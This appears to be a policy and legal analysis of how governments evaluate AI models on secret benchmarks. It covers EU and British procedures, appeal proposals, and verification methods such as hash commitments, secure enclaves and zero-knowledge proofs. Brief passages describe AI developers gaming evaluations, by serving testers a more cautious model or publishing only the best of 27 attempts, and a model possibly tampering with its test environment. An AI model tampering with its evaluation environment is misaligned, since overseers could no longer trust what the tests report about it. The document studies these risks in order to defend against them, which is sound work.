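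The ruling in Heinrich's case does not prevent all secret testing. The EU's detection standards for airport scanners are in an unpublished decision addressed to governments, which can bind those governments once the Commission has notified them of it. A hidden test item also does not impose a duty by itself. But the ruling would support a developer facing a penalty for exceeding a threshold the Commission had never published.

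The EU's AI Act mostly avoids that problem. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to the public or the economy, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate its model's total, and can argue that the model poses no such risk even if it exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects that argument, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months.

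Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the developer complies with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand. It can later order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

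Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers already have under EU product-safety law. The authority must give the "exact grounds" for a decision and explain how to challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides. If the matter is too urgent for that, the developer must get a chance to respond as soon as possible after the decision, and the authority must then promptly review it.

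The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose fines followed on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

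These rights are much clearer than anything in the American order, but the Act does not expressly entitle a developer to inspect the Commission's test items. The court can replace the Commission's judgement with its own only on fines. A developer can ask the EU courts to annul an order to withdraw its model, but on complicated technical questions the courts usually look for clear mistakes and don't repeat the assessment. A firm whose model is off the market may care more about the withdrawal order than about the fine.

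### British closed hearings

In Britain, a judge can hold a closed hearing that excludes one side and its lawyers while the government presents secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded side's interests. Parliament created this system for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to civil lawsuits in 2013. Unlike the judges in the pilots' case, a British judge hears someone argue against the secret evidence.

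The special advocate can ask the judge to disclose more, question government witnesses and point out gaps. But after seeing the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the excluded side without the court's permission. The government can object to a proposed question, and the question may reveal what the advocate is trying to prove. Advocates have complained for years that they have little chance in practice of finding their own expert witnesses. Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the system for the government in 2022, recommended better support for advocates.

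This would be a particular problem in a dispute about an AI test. An advocate might see that a model failed 40 tasks after the same error message, but be unable to ask the developer's engineers what it meant. The engineers could partly prepare the advocate before they saw the evidence by explaining common faults, such as missing software or a time limit that cut the model off, and how to recognise them in a log.

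British courts sometimes require the government to give the excluded person a summary, or gist, detailed enough to let them instruct the advocate. The country's highest court required a gist in 2009 for people whose movements the government had severely restricted, but not in 2011 for Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who had lost a security clearance. A company's rights may therefore depend on how serious the restriction is.

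Bank Mellat's case shows that a company can win despite a closed hearing. In 2009 a British Treasury order shut the Iranian bank out of the UK's financial markets over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 2013 because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond first and could not justify singling it out from other Iranian banks. The judges had held a closed hearing because the government insisted that they needed to see secret material, but nothing in it affected their reasoning. In a later related case, the Court of Appeal held that the bank was entitled to a gist of the secret material.

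### Proposals for notice, written reasons and appeal

De Mooy proposes five questions for judging the American framework: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. A developer should receive a written account of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind the decision, with only narrow redactions for national security. It should be told how to get the restriction lifted and be able to appeal to a different government authority.

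De Mooy calls these rights the minimum in every other regulated field, including export controls. That claim is too strong, because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no specifics and internal export appeals go to an official in the same department. The FDA's appeal system, with its written reasons and deadlines, is a better model.

The proposal also needs a competent reviewer for appeals, since someone outside the NSA might have to rely on the agency's explanation of its own test. A reviewer who isn't an expert hacker could still check many things, such as whether the testers used the agreed tools, counted every attempt and applied the same threshold to other companies.

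De Mooy also wants a model to be free for release when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But a slow or understaffed tester could fail to catch a dangerous model in time, and a developer could make this more likely by giving the testers poor access. Starting the review period only once the testers have a working copy would deal with poor access. Slow or understaffed testing is a harder problem, because the government has few clear legal powers to stop a model that it would not be exporting or buying.

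De Mooy proposes that the agency publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end its authority until Congress renewed it. The figures might show that officials restricted one company far more often than its competitors, which would be useful evidence in a lawsuit, but they would not help a developer correct a wrong score.

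A draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web. Politico published the bill's confidential text in October 2026. The bill would reverse the order of events in June, when Anthropic lost access to its own market and had to argue its case afterwards.

Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress. The word "imminent" is a good reason for concern, because officials might be able to show that a model makes attacks on hospitals much easier without being able to say who will attack or when. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a standard that is hard for the government to meet. A lower standard, such as a substantial risk of serious harm, would let a court act sooner but would also stop more models that are harmless.

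A court hearing would not by itself solve the problem of secret evidence. If the main exhibit were a score on the classified benchmark, Congress would have to decide whether the developer's lawyers and engineers, or at least an independent expert acting for them, could examine it. Without such access, the developer would have little chance of showing that the score was wrong, even though the government would have to meet a stricter legal test.

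## Ways to check a hidden test without opening it to everyone

A judge or official hearing a dispute over a secret score will need evidence from someone who has examined the test. An agency can arrange this and still keep most of its tasks secret. Some methods rely on people both sides trust, and others on cryptography.

### Practice questions from the same pool

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, gives developers a practice version of its safety test. The test measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts about 12 hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool, each with 1,000 per hazard. MLCommons grades models on the official set and keeps it secret. Developers can ask for the whole practice set, and anyone can download a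 tenth of it.

MLCommons also hides part of the scoring. Several AI models score each answer together, and a developer with copies of them could block exactly the answers they would mark down. But according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a developer can take an online practice test on roughly half of the full set of prompts, scored by the same private models. The developer may use the results internally but not publish them under MLCommons' name.

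Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance rarely produces a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points, so the developer has probably tuned its model to the practice prompts, or something about the test conditions has changed. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the same gap could easily be due to chance. If the 200-task hacking test had a matching practice set of 200 tasks, the margin for chance would be about 10 points, so a developer that scored 46% in practice and 54% on the real test couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

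A practice set also shares the faults of the pool it came from. Ghosh and colleagues believe the jury is the largest source of error in AILuminate. They designed it to miss as few dangerous answers as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe ones as dangerous, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. A developer that practises with the same jury will get the same errors in practice and in the official test.

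Hacking tests pose a further problem because practice tasks that match the hidden ones are as useful to an attacker as to the developer. The agency could publish only harmless tasks, but the developer would then learn less about its likely score.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design while hiding its questions.

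The owner of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An agency could similarly publish how well scores on its hacking test predict what models do against real, defended networks, which no practice set can show.

### Reviewers on the developer's own staff

A developer could instead nominate two or three of its security engineers for clearance. After the agency had scored the model, the engineers would visit a government building to read the tasks, the scoring programs and the record of every attempt. They know how their model usually behaves, which would help them notice errors. For example, the model might have failed 15 tasks because a tool never started, or a scoring program might have counted an unfinished attack as a success.

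Their managers might hear only that 12 of the 200 tasks were unsound and that the agency had agreed to rescore the model. They could then decide whether to accept the verdict, but they could not tell uncleared colleagues which skill to remove from the model.

The agency would need some assurance that the reviewers weren't helping the company train on the tasks. It could show them the material only after the verdict and bar them from training work for a year or two. Like the nuclear plants and the banks, the reviewers would also have little reason to report mistakes that favoured their employer.

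### An assessor that does not write the standard

An outside assessor, which has no product to defend, could check a hidden test. Mingyan Liu proposed such an assessor for the American hacking benchmark in an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu's main objection is that the NSA controls both the test and the verdict, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch errors.

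Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-run institutions that depend on federal support. The centers Liu proposes already have secure buildings and staff who do classified work.

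The government would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a center, and the developer would give the center access directly. The center would run the tests in isolation and keep full logs and a copy of the code. In a classified report, the center would conclude for each standard that the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or was "undetermined". The NSA's director would make the final decision after receiving this report.

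The third verdict is useful when a score is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 100 of 200 tasks, a model that solves 108 could easily have fallen below it by luck, so an honest assessor would call the result undetermined.

The memo's full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, gives rough costs of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. This would pay for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, or about $0.7 million to $3.3 million each once the centers were running. The yearly cost is two to five times CAISI's whole budget. Liu estimates that the work would take 38 to 58 staff years annually, including 20 to 30 for running the tests and 6 to 10 for writing reports. The total is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff years that Congress currently lets the Defense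 Department use at such centers. Liu calls the staffing estimate hypothetical because the department does not publish what each center's projects require.

The developer would learn little from this proposal. Liu complains that developers cannot check whether officials treat every firm alike, but the proposed report goes to the government, and the memo doesn't provide for the developer to get a copy. The proposal would address that complaint only if a cleared employee of the developer read the report.

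Liu also overstates the centers' independence by arguing that they would have no stake in the result. They don't take money from AI developers, which is an advantage. But they rely on long relationships with the agencies that sponsor them, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A center that kept finding faults in the NSA's benchmark might worry about its next contract. Liu accepts that the centers are "not perfectly insulated", and they would still be better than an agency checking its own work.

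### A second laboratory

Two laboratories can also run the same tasks on the same model and compare results, as European laboratories do with airport scanners. If each laboratory runs every task once on the inconsistent model described earlier, which solves 24 of the 200 tasks only half the time, their results will differ on about 12 tasks by chance. If they differ on 40, the laboratories have probably used different tools or scoring, and they can compare their logs on those 40 tasks to find out which.

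Testers who compare models first have to agree on what to keep the same. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. It advises testers always to use the same scoring criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Testers who adjust their prompts along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should also check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

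The guidance is of limited use for hacking tests because it doesn't cover tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps. Two laboratories testing an agent would also have to agree on its software, time limits and target machines.

The developer learns from a second laboratory's result whether the first result was a fluke or was caused by the first laboratory's set-up, but not whether the answer key is right, since both laboratories used it. To check the key, the laboratories would have to write separate tasks from the same published standard, which would cost much more and make any difference in scores harder to explain.

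### Models with known scores

A cheaper check is to test the new model alongside a control, a model whose abilities people already know. Ghosh and colleagues used OLMo v1.0, an older model with less safety training. OLMo's makers publish its training data, so outsiders can search it for test questions.

An agency could add two even simpler controls. A program that does nothing should score zero, so any credit it gets means the scoring is faulty. A human expert's solution should pass every task, so a failure suggests a fault in the task or its scoring. The agency could publish both totals without describing any of the tasks. It could also rerun the same old model every few months, and a change in its score would suggest that the test had changed.

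AILuminate grades chatbots against a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best-performing models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot that gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference gets "Good", and one that gives at least three times as many gets "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues argue that this comparison largely cancels out the jury's errors, because the jury makes the same kinds of mistakes about the reference models.

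Comparing a chatbot with a reference doesn't always cancel out the jury's errors. Suppose that 1% of the reference's answers and 3% of the chatbot's are actually unacceptable, which should give the chatbot a "Poor". If the jury also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 3% and 4.9%. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the chatbot gets a "Fair". False alarms make every model look more like the reference, which helps bad models.

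### Opening old tasks

An agency can also publish tasks once it stops using them, as the NRC does with reactor operators' examinations. Outsiders can then check the wording, answers and scoring, and a developer can rerun its model on tasks the model failed. Any correction may come too late to save a product launch, but an agency has a reason to write tasks carefully if it knows outsiders will eventually read them.

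MLCommons (2026) has a detailed plan for replacing AILuminate's prompts, but it does not promise to publish the old ones. Staff will retire a prompt when measurements show that it no longer separates good models from bad ones, rather than on a fixed date. After each change, they will check that the set still covers all 12 hazards across a suitable range of difficulty. They will also record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why it was included. MLCommons intends to keep these rules public even though the prompts are private.

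The plan is meant to address how quickly benchmarks stop being useful. BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave 26 of them a median longevity score of 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. BenchRisk seems to have developed from a questionnaire that AILuminate's own developers filled in, which would have given their benchmark an advantage.

Retired tasks are not a fair sample of the test. If staff withdraw tasks because they work badly, the published ones will have more faults than those still in use. If staff choose which ones to publish, they may pick the best. An agency could avoid both problems by retiring and publishing a few tasks at random each year, except any that would still help an attacker. But outsiders would see none of the most dangerous tasks, which may matter most to the verdict.

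### A code that fixes the test in advance

These arrangements don't stop an agency from quietly replacing a task after seeing a model's answers, or from giving one company a harder set of tasks. A commitment, a short published code that ties the agency to one version of a hidden file, would let others detect a change.

The agency makes the code with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two files with the same string.

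Before testing starts, the agency puts the tasks, answers, scoring programs, time limits and threshold into a file, adds a long random number, and publishes a code calculated from the file. The random number prevents people from guessing the contents. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100%, anyone could calculate the codes for all 100 possibilities and see which one matched. Later the agency gives the file to a referee, who recalculates the code and compares it with the published one.

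This simple version forces the agency to show the referee the whole file. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it reveal one task at a time. Suppose there are four tasks, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, each with its own random number, and *h* is the hash function. The agency calculates a code for each task, then a code for each pair of codes, and finally a single code for the whole test:

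*P* = *h*(*h*(*A*), *h*(*B*))

*Q* = *h*(*h*(*C*), *h*(*D*))

published code = *h*(*P*, *Q*)

If the developer disputes task *C*, the agency gives the referee *C* and its random number, along with *h*(*D*) and *P*. The referee calculates *h*(*C*), combines it with *h*(*D*) to get *Q*, and combines *P* with *Q*. If the result matches the published code, *C* is the task the agency fixed in advance. The referee learns nothing about the contents of *A*, *B* or *D*. A test with 200 tasks needs eight rounds of pairing, so the agency would supply at most eight codes with the disputed task.

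A commitment proves that nobody changed the test, but it doesn't show that the test was good, because a confusing task with the wrong answer also has a valid code. Nor does it show that the agency ran the tasks properly or added up the score correctly, so the agency should also commit to the records of the model's attempts before it announces the result. It must publish only one code for each version of the test, or it could prepare ten versions and later reveal whichever suited it.

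The hash function has to remain secure. OpenAI and Anthropic's December announcement concerned encryption, but it is a good reason not to assume any cryptographic method will stay secure forever. An agency could publish codes from two unrelated hash functions in case someone breaks one of them.

### A referee checks 40 tasks

Suppose the agency in the 200-task example has published such a code. The developer's model solved 108 tasks, and a score of 100 or more triggers restrictions. The developer suspects scoring mistakes, so the two sides appoint a cleared referee to check 40 tasks.

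Neither the agency nor the developer should choose the 40 tasks, because the agency could pick tasks it had already checked, and the developer might ask only about failures in its own model's tools. Instead, each side can choose a secret random number and publish a commitment to it, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. They then reveal the two numbers and combine them to make the draw.

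The agency reveals the 40 tasks and the matching attempts to the referee, who finds that the agency mis-scored four of them. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%, or about 8 to 46 mis-scored tasks in the whole test.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If all four were failures that the agency counted as successes, the best estimate is 20 such mistakes in the whole test, and the model's correct score would be about 88, well below the threshold. At the low end of the interval, with eight mistakes, the score would be exactly 100 and the restrictions would still apply. If two of the four errors helped the developer and two hurt it, they would roughly cancel out and the verdict would probably stand. If all four hurt the developer, it has a strong argument for rescoring all 200 tasks, and the referee can say so publicly without describing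 any of the tasks.

If the referee had instead checked 60 tasks and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below about 5%. That limit applies even to a very large test, and the result here is a little stronger because the referee would have checked nearly a third of the tasks. If nine or more of the 200 tasks were mis-scored, a random draw of 60 would miss all of them less than 4% of the time. It would take at least nine mistakes to bring a score of 108 below 100, so the developer would have little reason to keep arguing about the scoring.

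The referee could save time by checking only the 108 tasks that the agency counted as solved. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 of those would be about as reassuring as finding none in a sample of 60 from the whole test. But this shortcut would miss any successes that the agency wrongly rejected, which the public also has an interest in.

### Hidden tests on a private model

The referee can check the test afterwards, but the test may no longer be secret by then. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, each task arrives as readable text. The developer may promise not to keep the tasks, and *Double Blind Evals* describes contracts and "zero-logging" systems meant to enforce such promises, but the evaluator has to trust that they work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets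 particularly poorly.

The developer may also know that it is being tested. MLCommons has to arrange special access with AI companies, because thousands of requests for dangerous information would otherwise trigger their abuse detectors. A dishonest company could then give the tester a more cautious model than its customers get. MLCommons forbids companies from advertising a result for a system that differs from the one it tested, and can ban those that do.

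A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that can run a hidden test on a private model. *TRUCE* (2024) describes the basic approach, in which the developer encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts its test so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result.

The chip's manufacturer builds in secret numbers that the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read the files.

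Both sides still need to know what software the enclave is running, since a program inside it could send the test to the developer. The chip therefore signs a hash of the software. Each side can build the software from its public source code, calculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. They upload their files only if the hashes match.

Both the developer's code and the evaluator's may contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which include multiplying numbers but not opening a network connection. Before the code runs, both sides must approve it and agree on who will receive the result.

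#### What the trials achieved

The first trials used little or no secret material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, acknowledges this in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It worked on the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tested the cost on ordinary processors. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the first trial with a company's private model and other organisations' secret prompts.

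| Trial | Model | Test | Extra cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined and partners, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | Five entries from a public biology dataset | Not the aim of the trial |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | A model compressed to four bits per weight | 500 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks | About double |
| Google and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model | Unused AILuminate prompts, and a secret set from Singapore | Under 5% more computing |

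The overheads in the 2025 experiment and the 2026 trial aren't directly comparable. In the 2025 experiment, the enclave took half of the machine's processor cores, so the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large to get the same computing power. Compressing the model also slightly lowered its scores, so the enclave tested a somewhat different model from the original. The 5% figure for the 2026 trial comes from Nvidia, which made the chip.

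In the 2026 trial, Google's model ran on a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The researchers next plan to link many enclaves. They found that computing power was less of an obstacle than the time people spent working on legal agreements and reading code.

The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intended. An enclave protects both sides if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. But Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI, the nonprofit that ran the AILuminate prompts, knowingly accepted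 these limits. A stricter trial would use a cloud company with no stake in the score.

#### What the developer gets out of it

Google could not see the prompts or Gemini's answers, and AVERI's own staff scored the answers. An enclave like this mainly helps the tester. If Gemini had done badly, Google would have been no better able to find a wrongly scored answer than any other company with a hidden result.

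The developer would gain more if the enclave signed a receipt containing the score, the hash of the model, and the hash of the test and scoring program. Two competing companies could then compare receipts to confirm that they had taken the same test, without either seeing it. If a company later released a different model under the same name, anyone allowed to hash its weights could see that the hash didn't match the receipt.

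Publishing every receipt would also make it harder to hide repeated attempts. *Double Blind Evals* reports that researchers found one leading AI company had tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. An enclave would have kept all 27 attempts private unless its rules required disclosure.

Hacking tests would be harder to run this way than lists of prompts, because the agency would also have to put the model's tools and the computers it attacks inside the protected area. The researchers speculate that an enclave could stop a test if the model tampered with its surroundings, because the software's hash would no longer match. But they describe taking the hash as the software loads, so catching a change during a test would need continual checks. An intelligence agency may also refuse to send classified tasks to a commercial cloud,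 however good the encryption is. It could instead run an enclave in its own building, where the enclave would mainly protect the developer's weights from the agency.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Proofs that reveal only the result

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI benchmarks in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model on public questions, and produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the answers behind its claimed score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

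South and colleagues demonstrated the method on several real models and say it works for any standard neural network, though the computing required varies by model. Because the proof has to cover the arithmetic the model performs, producing it takes far more computing than running the model. For the largest models, an enclave is therefore more practical at present.

The method also keeps the model private but makes the questions public, while a classified test needs to keep its questions secret. A developer could train its model on the public questions and the proof would still be valid.

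A narrower proof might be more useful to an agency. The agency could commit to its answer key and to the model's answers, then prove that exactly 108 of the 200 answers matched the key, without revealing either. Comparing 200 answers takes very little computing compared with running a large model. This would suit questions with fixed answers, but many hacking tasks have no answer key, only a program that checks whether an attack worked. For those tasks, the agency would have to prove that it ran the program correctly, which is much harder. Even where there is an answer key, the proof would not show that the key was correct.
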